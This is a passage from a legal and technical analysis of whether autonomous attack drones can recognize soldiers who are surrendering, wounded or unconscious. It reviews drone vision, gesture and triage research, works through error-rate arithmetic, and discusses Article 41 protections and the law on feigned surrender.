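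The Ukrainian project asks soldiers to phone when they reach the meeting place, but the ICRC's commentary counts an attempt to communicate with one's own side as a hostile act. From above, a soldier calling the hotline looks the same as one calling his own artillery, so a call made to surrender could be mistaken for a hostile act.

Ukrainian operators deal with these problems by telling the soldier what to do and staying with him. An autonomous drone could do some of this by flashing a light or dipping to acknowledge the raised hands, playing a recording that tells him to stay put or follow, and reporting his position. The report matters because other weapons may be on their way. In Articles of War, Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte asked how a drone operator's unit would let other friendly forces know that a man walking across the battlefield had surrendered. Drones without a data link, like those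 in the reported test near Bakhmut, couldn't report the surrender, so each drone that arrived would have to recognize it independently. If each drone recognized surrender 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, a soldier who met ten of them would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving them all.

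## How well machines detect signs of surrender

The 95 percent figure per drone was an assumption, because nobody seems to have published a test of how often a machine recognizes surrender. For a useful test, researchers would film many people surrendering, and many others doing things that look similar, from the heights and distances at which a drone would encounter them. They would then count how many surrenders the machine missed and how many other actions it mistook for surrender. Armies and manufacturers may have run such tests in private. The public evidence consists of proposals, manufacturers' claims and research on related problems, such as using drones to recognize people signaling for rescue.

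### Proposals and manufacturers' claims

The most specific proposal is *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), by Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg. It suggests collecting drone videos from the internet and military archives, labelling the people in them who are wounded or surrendering, and training a small image classifier on the labelled videos. If the classifier recognized a protected person, the drone would abort its attack or refer the decision to an operator. The paper doesn't report a trained system. Its eight example stills, taken from YouTube, show wounded or dead soldiers, a stretcher team and soldiers in hiding, but nobody surrendering.

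Anyone who built this training set today would find more footage of surrender, mostly from Ukraine. But the published videos leave out people who died trying to surrender, so a system trained on them would learn to recognize the clearest surrenders. It would still score well if its designers tested it on similar videos.

In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) were fairly optimistic that AI could learn to recognize basic signs of surrender, and they rated the difficulty between easy and hard. This was an expert judgement, and they had no test of surrender detection to support it.

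Companies make stronger claims. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge*, Stephen Bornstein, co-founder of the Australian company Athena AI, describes an exercise in which specialists who direct air strikes used the company's software. Civilians and "protected persons" changed roles during the scenario, and Bornstein says the software led to faster and more lawful decisions, but he gives no figures. People made the decisions, and it is unclear whether any of the protected persons were surrendering.

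The oldest claim that machines can already recognize surrender is about South Korean sentry guns, which Wood cites as evidence. The best known is the SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin developed in the 2000s to guard the border with North Korea. According to press reports at the time, it could recognize an intruder's raised arms and hold its fire. Neither the company nor the South Korean military seems to have published test results for this function, such as how many people they tried it on or how often it failed. Even if it worked, it is weak evidence about what a drone can do, because its task was unusually easy. A fixed gun watches the same strip of ground every day, and an intruder walking towards it is upright and facing the camera. A drone over a trench has a moving camera, an unfamiliar background and a steep view of someone who may be half hidden.

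### Finding a person and reading their pose

To recognize surrender from video, a system usually has to find a person, locate their limbs, look for a weapon, follow the person's movements for a few seconds and infer what those movements mean. Engineers have tested each of these steps for other purposes, mostly rescue, delivery and policing.

*FlyPose* (Farooq, Brenner and Stütz, 2026) presents a system for finding people from a drone and estimating their poses. Its detector draws a box around each person, and a separate model then marks 17 body points inside the box, such as the wrists, elbows and shoulders. Other software can use these points to determine whether the wrists are above the head.

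Height makes detection much harder. The detector scored about 61 out of 100 on ordinary photographs, mostly taken from ground level, but only 27 on a deliberately difficult set of 104 aerial images taken from 5 to 50 metres up. The score also falls when the detector finds someone but draws a loose box around them, so 27 doesn't mean it missed three people out of four. But the team accepted that their small, fast detector would miss tiny figures in the background, since nobody could read a stable pose from so few pixels anyway.

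Failing to detect a person at all is usually harmless, because a drone that attacks only what it detects will fly past them. Detecting the person but missing a raised arm is more dangerous. Farooq and colleagues report that in images taken from above, their detector frequently drew a bounding box that left out an extended arm or included a background object that resembled one. The pose model processes only the part of the image inside the box, so if the box cuts off a raised arm, the later steps have little chance of recovering it.

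The viewing angle can make a pose hard to recognize even when the bounding box is correct. Arms pointing straight up look long from the side, but from directly overhead they look like little more than a pair of hands beside a helmet. The torso and head also hide other parts of the body. A drone could reduce this problem by approaching low or circling for a side view, though a low approach gives it less of a view into a trench.

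Camouflage, crowding and cover cause further errors. The FlyPose system still had trouble when a person blended strongly into the background or when several people stood close together in one bounding box. Soldiers wear camouflage to blend in, and those surrendering in a group may well stand close together. Someone in a trench may show only their head and forearms, so the software has to estimate the position of the rest of the body.

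Darkness is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. When Farooq and colleagues added thermal images to their detector's training data, its score on a set of infrared drone pictures rose from 3 to about 50 out of 100. The poses it read from thermal images were still less reliable than those from colour images, and it more often confused a person's left and right limbs. This confusion may not matter much for detecting surrender, since recognizing two raised hands doesn't require telling left from right.

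Smoke and dust can completely block an ordinary camera's view. In their comparison of sensors, Hinck and colleagues note that thermal cameras can see through some materials, but have limited resolution and can pick up interference from other heat sources. Battlefields have many such sources, including fires and hot engines. Thermal cameras also don't show colour. Devitt and colleagues note that a pilot using an infrared sensor may be unable to make out the coloured marking on a hospital. A white flag could be just as hard to recognize.

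### Looking for a weapon and following the movement

A rifle is much smaller than a person, so software stops detecting it at a shorter distance. In *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (Maligireddy, Parla and colleagues, 2025), a basic detector mistook a mobile phone and an infrared thermometer for guns. It scored 0.41 out of 1 overall but 0.15 on small objects. The study used material such as film stills and security-camera images, which usually show people from much closer than a drone would. Hands, shadows and other people often hid the guns.

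To recognize surrender, software has to establish that a weapon is absent, and failing to detect one is poor evidence of that. The gun researchers' collection of 9,500 images included only 50 that they classed as benign, so it was poorly suited to training software to recognize unarmed people. They proposed using pose as an extra clue, because people holding guns tend to stand in a distinctive way. Pose should help distinguish a gun from a phone or a book, but it would help less in detecting a rifle slung across the back of someone whose hands are up.

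Designers could avoid the problem by treating raised hands as sufficient and ignoring any weapons the person is carrying. This would fit the law fairly well, since a soldier can surrender with raised arms while still carrying a rifle, but the autonomous weapon would probably spare more people who were still fighting. Hinck and colleagues suggested putting a radio tag in every portable weapon so that drones could treat anyone without a tag as protected. Every manufacturer in the world would have to cooperate, and armies would have to refit the rifles they already own. The tag would also keep transmitting if a soldier surrendered while still carrying the rifle.

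A single image often can't show whether someone is surrendering. A person with both arms in the air might be giving up, climbing out of a trench or about to throw something. The system therefore has to track the same person's movement across images, even as the drone moves and smoke or other people get in the way.

In *ATRACT*, Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of recognition for medical purposes. Healthy cadets acted out six scripted behaviours in front of a small commercial drone: crawling, running, limping, collapsing, and moving as if they had an arm or head injury. The system identified the right behaviour 85.7 percent of the time, but it also used data from chest sensors that recorded the cadets' heart rate, breathing and movement. Enemy soldiers won't be wearing those sensors, which the team included partly because they consider video from the air brittle by itself.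 None of the six behaviours was surrender, and the cadets knew what they were meant to act out.

Errors at each step add up, so a good score for pose estimation alone is fairly weak evidence of how well the whole system would work. As a made-up example, suppose that once the drone has found a person, each of the four remaining steps works 95 percent of the time, failures are independent, and any failure means a missed surrender. Together, these steps would recognize only about 81 percent of surrenders. Some systems go straight from video to a judgement without separate steps, so this calculation would not apply to them.

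### What gesture datasets measure

Gesture recognition is the closest thing to surrender detection that researchers have tested thoroughly. Most of the work aims to let people direct a robot or drone with hand signals. *FR-GESTURE* (Foteinos, Angelidis et al., 2026) lists several earlier datasets and adds a new one for firefighters and other first responders who work with ground robots.

| Dataset | Built for | Gestures | People | Samples | Distance |
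|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATOPS (2011) | Drones | 24 | 20 | 9,600 | Not given |
| UAV-Gesture (2019) | Drones | 13 | 8 | 119 | Not given |
| AUTH UAV Gesture (2021) | Drones | 6 | 20 | 4,930 | Not given |
| LRHG (2021) | Drones | 10 | 8 | 4,320 | 1–7 m |
| MD-UHGRD (2024) | Drones | 19 | 5 | 20,000 | 3–10 m |
| URGR (2024) | Ground robots | 5 | 16 | 347,483 | 1–25 m |
| FR-GESTURE (2026) | Ground robots | 12 | 7 | 3,312 | 1–7 m |

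The number of people in a dataset matters more than the number of samples, because pictures of the same person raising their hands are nearly identical. No dataset in the table has more than 20 people, and the one with 20,000 samples has five. The distances are also short. The longest is 25 metres, which a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers in 1.25 seconds.

A dispute about a drone rescue system shows how misleading the resulting scores can be. In 2021, Chang Liu and Tamás Szirányi reported that their system recognized ten gestures and other body movements from drone video with more than 99 percent accuracy, including "Attention" and "Cancel" gestures for starting and ending communication with the drone. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, argued that the test couldn't show how well the system would work on people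 it hadn't trained on. The data came from six people, and the researchers had randomly assigned 90 percent of the samples to training and 10 percent to testing. Since 10 percent of six people is less than one person, they can't have reserved anyone for testing. The system had almost certainly trained on pictures of the same people it was tested on, possibly taken a fraction of a second apart.

A system can do well on such a test by learning the builds and movements of six particular people. Varga noticed that it did slightly better on the test pictures than on the training pictures, which is suspicious if the test pictures are supposed to be new to it. In a follow-up paper, *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), Varga gave the original study to six AI language models, and all six identified the same flaw. This adds modest evidence, since the prompt had asked them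 to look for such problems. Varga's critique relies on the published paper and doesn't include a new test, so we still don't know how well the system would do with people it wasn't trained on.

The FR-GESTURE experiments give some idea of how much worse models can perform on people who were not in their training data. Foteinos and colleagues tested four models. When pictures of all seven people were in both the training and test sets, the best model scored 96.4 percent on a measure that combines missed gestures and false detections. It scored 87.7 percent on a person left out of training, while another model fell from 90.9 to 39.7 percent. These results are for one unseen person, so the numbers might be quite different for someone else.

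Their dataset includes the classic gesture of surrender, raised hands, but there it means "I need help", and the robot responds by alerting the command centre. Raised hands with the palms crossed above the head mean that the operation has finished, and pointing at the head with both hands means "come to me". A drone trained on these signals would recognize a surrendering soldier's pose but classify it as a request for help. A designer could change the label, but the meaning of the pose would still depend on the situation, because a firefighter and a soldier can hold their arms in the same way for different reasons.

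The scores may understate how well a model would work in a weapon, because confusing raised hands with crossed palms loses points on the firefighters' test but wouldn't be a serious mistake if the weapon held its fire in both cases. They are too high in another respect, because every picture in FR-GESTURE shows someone making one of the 12 signals. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the model would detect a signal in someone carrying ammunition or adjusting a helmet, and a weapon would encounter far more people doing things like that than surrendering.

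The seven volunteers were white university students in casual clothes, and five were men. Foteinos and colleagues acknowledge that this may cause problems with real responders, who wear helmets, masks and gloves. It would cause similar problems with soldiers in body armour. Soldiers under fire may also be exhausted or injured, and able to raise only one arm. More varied data would probably fix some of this, but realistic examples of terrified people surrendering are harder to collect, and staged ones may differ from them in ways that nobody notices until the system fails.

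### Models that interpret what they see

In 2015, Sparrow expected robots to struggle to recognize surrender because they would have difficulty building an accurate model of the world from their sensors, and because the signals people use to surrender depend on context. The first reason is now dated as a general claim, since software routinely finds people and reads their poses in good conditions. The remaining failures are fairly specific and involve distance, steep angles and obstructed views. The second reason has held up better, though the technology for dealing with context has changed completely.

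A vision-language model takes in images or video and answers questions about them in words. It doesn't need a complete list of surrender signals. It could in principle detect that a man has thrown away his rifle, that two others have come out behind him and that one of them is waving a shirt, and infer that they are surrendering. The ICRC thinks no target profile can capture this kind of judgement, so it matters how well these models interpret human behaviour.

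Results published up to the end of 2025 weren't impressive. Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, showed models videos of 86 mimed actions. The models did significantly worse than humans, even though mime is a fairly easy form of body language, because performers exaggerate their movements and people mostly agree about what they mean. A soldier pleading with a drone from a trench, as one did near Bakhmut in 2023, is also miming in a sense, but his gestures may be harder to recognize because he isn't trained to make them clear.

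*Gestura* (2025) tested whether models could describe the intention behind free-form gestures. General-purpose models often gave vague or generic descriptions, and the paper notes that similar gestures can express different intentions depending on small variations or the situation. Its own system did better by combining a general model with precise information about hand positions. If that approach carries over, the pose software described above might be more useful to a weapon when combined with a vision-language model than on its own. But a distant drone may not see the hands in that much detail.

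Only one of these tests used images from drones. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models more than 5,700 multiple-choice questions about real drone footage in *MM-UAVBench*. One group of questions concerned the intentions of people or vehicles. Human volunteers answered 88.7 percent of a sample of these correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Dai and colleagues concluded that current models struggle with drone footage in general, and more with reasoning about a scene than with basic perception. Each person they marked in the images took up an average of 0.2 percent of the picture. At the dataset's average resolution, a person that size would be about 40 pixels wide and 80 high, and a raised hand would be a few pixels across.

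None of the three tests covered surrender, and the models used are now at least a year old. Vision-language models have improved quickly, so the best current ones would probably do better. Many models can probably already tell whether a person in a clear picture has both hands above their head. The results give more reason to doubt that models can make harder judgements, such as whether a man walking towards the drone with one arm raised is surrendering, waving to a comrade or shielding his eyes.

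### What fits on a small drone

An autonomous weapon without a data link has to do all this on its own computer. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, explains that engineers can train compact object detectors on ordinary graphics cards and then run them on much smaller and cheaper hardware, including some that manufacturers now build into drones. It is therefore practical for a weapon's own computer to detect people and vehicles. Bornstein told Inside Unmanned Systems that Athena's software once processed one frame of high-definition video per second, and now processes five frames per second of much sharper 4K video on hardware of the same size.

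Drones can also read people's poses on board. The FlyPose system took about 20 milliseconds to process an image containing one person, which is fast enough for live video. But it ran on a powerful compact computer aboard a quadcopter that can weigh up to 35 kilograms at take-off and carried about 4 kilograms of cameras and other sensing equipment. The cheap drones that both sides use by the thousand in Ukraine are far smaller. Farooq and colleagues also couldn't get their most accurate pose model to run on that computer, so they flew with a smaller one, which scored 66 on a standard set of drone images, compared with 73 for the most accurate model.

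Vision-language models need much more computing power. Some of the smaller ones in the *Gestura* comparison have seven billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even compressed heavily, to half a byte per parameter, such a model takes up about 3.5 gigabytes of memory, and processing video requires more. A good onboard computer could hold it but might take seconds to produce an answer. The strongest models run in data centres. A drone could use them only over a data link, and a link that can carry video to a data centre can usually carry it to a person too. The data centre would still have an advantage if an army had thousands of drones in the air and too few people to watch them.

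Speed makes surrender harder to detect. Suppose a drone can read a pose from 40 metres away, which is about the greatest height FlyPose is meant for, and flies at its target at 20 metres per second. It then has two seconds, or ten images at five frames per second, to recognize a surrender and turn away. A drone that hovers or circles first would have much longer, and could wait to see whether the person's hands stay up. But a hovering drone is easier to shoot down, and it uses up its battery. How well a weapon detects surrender therefore depends partly on how its commander chooses to fly it, and a recognition score measured on a hovering drone may not apply to one that dives.

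### What an error rate would mean in practice

Suppose someone did build a surrender detector and measured its error rates. To keep the arithmetic easy, assume that drones detect 1,000 enemy soldiers, of whom 20 are surrendering. Assume also that the detector recognizes 95 percent of the surrenders and wrongly flags 5 percent of the soldiers who are still fighting as surrendering.

| | Flagged as surrendering | Not flagged | Total |
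|---|---|---|---|
| Surrendering | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Still fighting | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Although the detector correctly classifies 95 percent of surrendering soldiers and 95 percent of the others, only 19 of its 68 flags, or about 28 percent, are correct. So few of the soldiers are surrendering that even a small error rate among the others produces more false flags than real ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect.

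How much false flags matter depends on what happens next. If the drone simply holds its fire, the attacker spares 49 soldiers who were still fighting and can still attack the other 931. Many commanders could accept that. If a human checks each flag instead, about seven in ten will turn out to be false, and the checker may begin to dismiss flags without looking carefully. The attacker could then kill more people who have surrendered than if the drone had held its fire at every flag.

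Each surrendering soldier has a 5 percent chance of being missed by the detector, whether 20 soldiers are surrendering or 200. If 200 of the 1,000 soldiers surrendered, perhaps because their position was collapsing, the detector would miss ten of them instead of one, and more would be killed. Yet the share of its flags that were correct would rise from 28 percent to 83 percent (190 of 230). An army that judged the detector by that share might therefore rate it highest in the battle where the most surrendering soldiers were killed.

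One person may also meet several drones. With a 5 percent miss rate and independent errors, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of ten drones will attack. In a trench that drones visit all day, a person trying to surrender could be very likely to be killed.

Real errors wouldn't be independent. Ten drones of the same type run the same software and may all look at the same soldier through the same smoke. If the first one misses the surrender because he can raise only one arm, the second will probably miss it for the same reason. In the extreme case, every drone misses the same 5 percent of people and recognizes everyone else. The average person's chance of being attacked would stay at 5 percent however many drones came, but anyone in that 5 percent would die at the first encounter.

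A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose 90 percent of surrendering people do so in good conditions, where each drone misses 1 percent of them, and the other 10 percent do so in smoke or half buried in rubble, where each drone misses 41 percent. The average miss rate is still 5 percent. Assuming the errors are otherwise independent, the chance of having been attacked after ten encounters is about 10 percent for a person in good conditions and more than 99 percent for a person in bad conditions. The chance across both groups is about 19 percent, less than half of what the simple calculation gives. But most of the people in bad conditions would have been safer staying hidden.

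Linked errors also make it less useful for the drone to check many frames of video before it strikes. If the box around the person cuts off a raised arm in one frame, it will probably cut it off in the next, so a hundred frames taken over two seconds from nearly the same angle provide less evidence than a hundred independent views. Looking again from another side or adding a thermal camera would help more, because the second view is less likely to fail for the same reason.

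## How wounded and unconscious fighters can be recognized

A surrendering soldier wants the enemy to notice, so he makes a gesture that a camera might detect. A soldier unconscious from blood loss makes no gesture, yet Article 41 protects him too. The attacker or the weapon has to infer his condition from how he looks and what he doesn't do. If that inference is wrong, he can't wave or shout to correct it, as a surrendering soldier could if his raised hands went unnoticed.

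### Incapacity, not injury

Article 41 protects the wounded only if they can't defend themselves, so the severity of an injury matters only if it affects that ability. A man with a shattered leg who is still firing is a lawful target until he surrenders or can no longer fight, even if he will probably pass out within minutes. This is the easiest case for a machine to recognize, because gunfire produces a flash and a loud noise.

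Suppose another man has dropped his rifle and is crawling toward it. If he can reach and use it, he can defend himself, and going for it is probably a hostile act that would end any protection he had. But a camera shows only which way he is crawling. The rifle may lie between him and a comrade with bandages, or his hands may be too badly injured to fire it. An infantryman could shout at him to stop and see what he does. A drone could wait until he grasps the rifle, since waiting is less dangerous for the attacker than it would be for a soldier in the trench.

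A man lying still may be unconscious, dead, asleep, hiding or taking aim. A blast might have knocked him out for only half a minute. Article 41 sets no minimum duration for unconsciousness, so he is protected for that half minute and loses protection if he wakes and picks up his rifle.

A fighter lying still might also be pretending to be dead. In that case he isn't incapacitated and has no protection on that ground, but an attacker who spares him breaks no law. The greater danger is that soldiers who expect such tricks will shoot people who are helpless. Suspicion of a trick figured in a US marine's shooting of a wounded man in a Fallujah mosque in 2004. If designers programmed a weapon to treat stillness as a possible trick, every copy would do so.

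The hardest legal cases involve people who are conscious but badly hurt. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood grants that an unarmed soldier who has lost a limb is arguably out of the fight. Yet someone with one good arm might still throw a grenade or direct artillery by radio. Article 41 doesn't specify how incapacitated a fighter must be to gain protection, and a machine would need a way to decide.

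### What a nearby drone could be expected to notice

Wood relies on the Rendulic rule to argue that, in such cases, attackers who can see less have weaker obligations. A pilot may therefore lawfully attack someone whom an infantryman in the trench would have to spare.

Wood reads Article 15 of the First Geneva Convention in the same way. It requires armies to take "all possible measures" to search for and collect the wounded without delay. Wood argues that this means only what a reasonable commander would do in the circumstances, and that nobody can search at every moment of a battle. On this reading, the article does not necessarily rule out repeatedly strafing a trench from the air.

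But the pilot's excuse depends on speed and distance, and a small attack drone ends its flight within arm's reach of the person it kills. Its camera may point at him for the whole approach, giving a closer view than the pilot of a fast jet gets. If the duty depends on distance and sensors, as Wood holds, then the drone's user has a duty closer to the infantryman's. Wood allows for this, since he expects machines to get better at judging wounds as optics and image recognition improve.

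Even at close range, a diving drone may have only about two seconds to examine a man on the ground, while an infantryman can listen for groans or call out and wait for an answer. The reply to Wood is therefore strongest for drones that hover or circle before striking. It still has some force for diving drones, because someone chose to make them dive.

### What sensors can establish about a casualty

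The most demanding public trials of remote casualty assessment come from rescue medicine. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a three-year contest, the Triage Challenge, which ended in November 2026. Teams sent drones and ground robots into mock disasters and battlefields to find casualties and report their injuries to medics. The casualties were actors and manikins with simulated injuries. People could sometimes steer the machines, but the software had to assess the casualties without human help.

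The definitions in DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) show what a machine can and can't learn about a person's condition without touching them. Posture is the simplest clue. Someone standing or walking counts as ambulatory, but someone lying down might be in almost any condition. Limb movement is more informative. The rules treat coordinated movement as normal, twitching as a possible sign of trouble, and no movement as a sign of unresponsiveness. A camera can also look for blood, and blood on at least four regions of the body counts as severe bleeding even if no wound is visible.

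Body heat helps a drone find a person in the dark but is poor evidence of their condition. A body can take hours to cool after death, so a thermal camera may show much the same shape whether the person is asleep, unconscious or recently dead.

Breathing and pulse can show that a person is alive. Radar can pick up the slight movement of a chest, and a good camera can sometimes detect the faint change in skin colour with each heartbeat. To score in the DARPA finals, a system had to come within three breaths a minute of the true breathing rate, which the organizers measured over the preceding 60 seconds. Its pulse reading had to be within five beats a minute of the true rate, measured over the preceding 10 seconds. The system could ask an actor to keep still, and the actor would do so for up to 30 seconds.

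An attack drone would have much less time. A resting adult takes a breath every three to five seconds, so a two-second dive may not include one full breath. The contest also let machines get very close to casualties. Its safety rules allowed ground robots to come within 2 metres, drones under 175 grams within 1 metre, and drones over 5 kilograms within 10 metres. At longer distances, or through body armour and mud, the signals would be weaker.

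Even a perfectly accurate pulse reading wouldn't settle whether a fighter is legally incapacitated, because a man lying in ambush also has a pulse. A fast pulse may come from fear, running or blood loss.

The most direct check for unconsciousness is to speak to the person. Under the DARPA rules, a casualty counts as unresponsive only if they don't move their limbs and make no sound after two spoken prompts. This check works when the casualty wants help, but an enemy soldier who hears an armed drone tell him to open his eyes has good reason to keep them shut. If he also stays silent, the weapon would probably mistake him for unconscious and spare him.

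### How well the machines did

DARPA held the 2025 round in Georgia. The University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again* describes the two scenarios as a daytime air crash and a night attack on a convoy. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition*, the test could include smoke, fog, darkness and loud noise, and rubble could hide some casualties completely. The winning team, DART, scored 536 points in one scenario and 192 in the other. Robotika scored 36 in total, and another team scored zero. DARPA reported that the third-placed team, Coordinated Robotics, detected vital signs and identified injury patterns despite the poor visibility.

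These points can't be converted into error rates, because DARPA didn't state a maximum score. Teams could also gain points by guessing. They earned four points for correctly judging whether a casualty was bleeding severely and lost two for a wrong answer, so a team that tossed a coin would have gained an average of one point per casualty. The gap between DART's two scores is more informative. DART scored almost three times as high in one scenario as in the other, which suggests that results from one setting may be a poor guide to another.

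RoboScout, the University of Maryland team, won the finals of the DARPA Triage Challenge and a $1.5 million prize. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the last scenario as a tornado that had just struck an outdoor market, leaving 54 casualties. Some were trapped in basements or slumped in cars, and others wandered around asking for help. The team used custom-built drones and three of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots.

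The championship score measured how well machines and medics worked together, and one fifth of it depended on how many badly injured casualties the medics treated in time. The win is therefore better evidence that the robots can help medics than that they can reliably diagnose unconsciousness.

DARPA also set minimum standards for its smaller prizes in the finals. To win the prize for locating casualties, a team had to find at least 60 percent of them. To win the prize for rapid triage, it had to sort casualties into five categories with at least 60 percent accuracy. The best teams may have done much better, but DARPA was willing to reward a system that got four casualties in ten wrong, even in a contest at the forefront of the field. An army could hardly accept a weapon that attacked four in ten unconscious soldiers.

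There is little else to go on, since the drone study in which cadets acted out injuries relied partly on sensors on their chests.

### From rescue to attack

Some of this technology should transfer to weapons fairly well. A system that finds people in smoke and can tell whether someone is walking or lying down would be useful to both a medic and an attacker. The contest machines also had to work without the internet, as weapons often must.

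A designer couldn't turn DARPA's triage categories into legal categories just by relabeling them, because medics need to know who to treat first, while an attacker needs to know who can still fight. A soldier who is bleeding heavily may be a medic's first priority and still be firing. Another with two broken arms may be able to wait for treatment but unable to hold a rifle. The triage categories also don't record whether a casualty has a weapon within reach.

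The consequences of error also differ. In the finals' test of locating casualties, a false alarm lost a team half the points it would have gained by finding a real casualty at the same moment. If a system estimates a probability *p* that it has found a casualty, the expected gain from reporting it is *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*). This is positive whenever *p* is more than one third, so a team should report anything above that threshold, leaving aside a cap on the number of reports. That is sensible when the worst result of a false alarm is a wasted trip for a medic.

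A weapon using the same cutoff would hold its fire only when a person had more than a one-in-three chance of being incapacitated, so it would attack someone with a 30 percent chance. If its designers considered killing an incapacitated person nine times as bad as sparing an active fighter, the weapon should instead hold its fire whenever the chance was above one in ten. The number nine is arbitrary, but any similar weighting would protect nearly everyone lying motionless on a recently shelled position.

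Missing a casualty during a rescue can also be fatal if help comes too late, but a medic may still correct the mistake by finding the person a few minutes later, whereas a lethal strike cannot be undone.

Unlike a rescue robot, an autonomous weapon doesn't need to distinguish the unconscious from the dead, because it should leave both alone. Its designers could therefore ignore pulse and breathing, the hardest signs to measure from a distance, and concentrate on detecting whether the person is plainly still fighting.

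Wood writes that attackers must either be able to recognize incapacitation or be limited so that they can't attack "unless an enemy is clearly not incapacitated". A drone limited in roughly this way might attack only people who are firing or running with a weapon in their hands. It would spare sleeping soldiers, men pretending to be dead and a sniper who hadn't yet fired. An army would give up many lawful targets this way, but it has no legal duty to attack them.

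This seems the most promising way to keep a machine from attacking the wounded, because it only has to detect visible activity, not diagnose an injury. It wouldn't work every time, since a dazed man staggering along with a rifle could look like an attacker, and someone might collapse in the last second before impact. It also doesn't solve the problem of recognizing surrender, because a soldier may have to stand up and move to give up.

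### In the power of a machine

Article 41 may protect others besides the wounded without requiring a signal from them. It also covers anyone "in the power of an adverse Party", and Umbrello and Wood argued in 2021 that this can include healthy, armed soldiers who face a far superior machine. One of their examples was infantry in the desert who could do nothing to harm a column of tanks.

Umbrello and Wood started from the ICRC's official commentary on the treaty, under which a defenceless enemy is protected even if he is still carrying his weapons. They thought this was too broad, because armies call in artillery and aircraft to strike enemies who can't hit back, and nobody thinks that this alone makes the strike illegal. They proposed replacing "defenceless" with "powerless". A powerless soldier can't prevent his own death or harm his attacker or anyone else on the attacker's side.

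They applied this to an autonomous Reaper, a large armed drone, on its way to kill an insurgent leader. It flies over a company of heavily armed fighters isolated in the hills, whose weapons can't harm it. The fighters are arguably out of the fight, so the drone should not attack them. If the same drone is protecting a team of Navy SEALs who run into the company on the ground, it may attack, because the fighters can kill the SEALs.

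The fighters are the same in both cases, so even a perfect camera pointed at them couldn't distinguish one case from the other. The drone would also need information about where its own side's troops were, and whether the fighters could reach them or call on somebody who could. Umbrello and Wood gave the example of Mosul, which Iraqi forces and their allies retook from the Islamic State. During the battle for a city, enemy fighters can still harm civilians, so it makes sense to treat them all as in combat unless they are surrendering or badly hurt. Once an army holds the city, arguably everyone inside is in its power. Districts may change hands daily, so Umbrello and Wood concluded that commanders must be able to change a weapon's targeting rules quickly and that no single standard would suit every machine.

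In practice, the tank crews wouldn't have to take the infantry prisoner or feed them. They would only have to hold their fire as long as the infantry avoided hostile acts, didn't try to escape and obeyed reasonable demands, such as throwing down their rifles so that the tanks could crush the weapons. A drone with no means of communicating couldn't make such a demand.

Umbrello and Wood also raised an objection that they couldn't answer directly. An army may lawfully bomb a train carrying tanks and their crews to the front, even while it is still too far away for the crews to harm anyone. They replied that the law is already inconsistent, since it protects a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in his barracks. That is a weak defence, because one inconsistency doesn't justify extending the protection to other cases. They also conceded that the infantry in the desert don't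 necessarily count as out of the fight, and that reasonable people would disagree about when someone is in an enemy's power.

Wood later doubted the wide reading, calling it "arguably incorrect" in a note to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. He rejects the commentary's suggestion that overwhelmingly superior firepower can force an adversary to stop fighting. Anyone still free and able to fight can choose to, even if it means certain death.

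The note doesn't quite answer the earlier argument. The infantry in the desert could keep shooting at the tanks, but the point in 2021 was that their shooting would achieve nothing. Wood's later view nevertheless fits the treaty better. Article 41 protects people who are unable to defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. If being unable to defend oneself were enough, the drafters wouldn't have needed to mention the cause. The wide reading would also have the strange result that the safer an army's weapons were from enemy fire, the fewer soldiers they could lawfully attack. And the company in the hills might still ambush a convoy the day after it was powerless against a Reaper.

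The wide reading is more persuasive for one unarmed soldier whom a drone has cornered and can watch for as long as its battery lasts. He can't hurt anyone for the moment, and if the attacker's troops are close enough to take him prisoner, killing him gains them very little. But a drone without a data link couldn't receive updates on whether those troops were coming.

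## Feigned surrender

A drone that detected every raised hand could still be deceived, because a soldier can raise both hands without meaning to stop fighting. Human soldiers have always faced this problem, but it matters more for an autonomous weapon because its designers' chosen response becomes a rule that the enemy can learn and exploit.

### What counts as perfidy

Under Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, faking surrender or injury is perfidy because it invites the enemy to trust in a legal protection "with intent to betray that confidence". By contrast, *Perfidy and ruses of war*, part of an online legal handbook from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses. Unlike a fake surrender, a decoy tank misleads the enemy about where the real tanks are without exploiting the enemy's willingness to obey the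 law.

Soldiers who simply stop shooting when a drone arrives haven't claimed any protection. Sparrow notes that they may hope a stronger enemy will overlook them or decide they aren't worth attacking. By contrast, Cottier's commentary, reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, counts a false offer of a ceasefire as perfidy if someone is killed or wounded as a result. The textbook chapter *Ruses and Perfidy* says that feigning wounds is not perfidy, although Article 37 lists feigned incapacity as an example of it. Whether playing dead is perfidy probably depends on the fighter's purpose. It is perfidy if he lies still so that he can shoot the medic, but not if he only wants a drone to fly past.

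Article 37 gives machines very little protection. According to CCDCOE, perfidy requires that an enemy be killed or injured (or, on a broader view, captured), so a cyber operation that damages only property doesn't qualify. By the same reasoning, a soldier who raises his hands, waits for an uncrewed drone to come lower and then shoots it down has probably not violated Article 37. He would violate it if he killed the soldiers who came to collect him. The text of the article gives less support than Sparrow suggests for his claim that tricking the weapon in this way is illegal as well as unethical. Article 38 forbids deliberate misuse of the flag of truce even if nobody is hurt, so a soldier who waved a white flag at the drone would be more likely to have broken the law than one who only raised his hands.

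### How suspected tricks affect later surrenders

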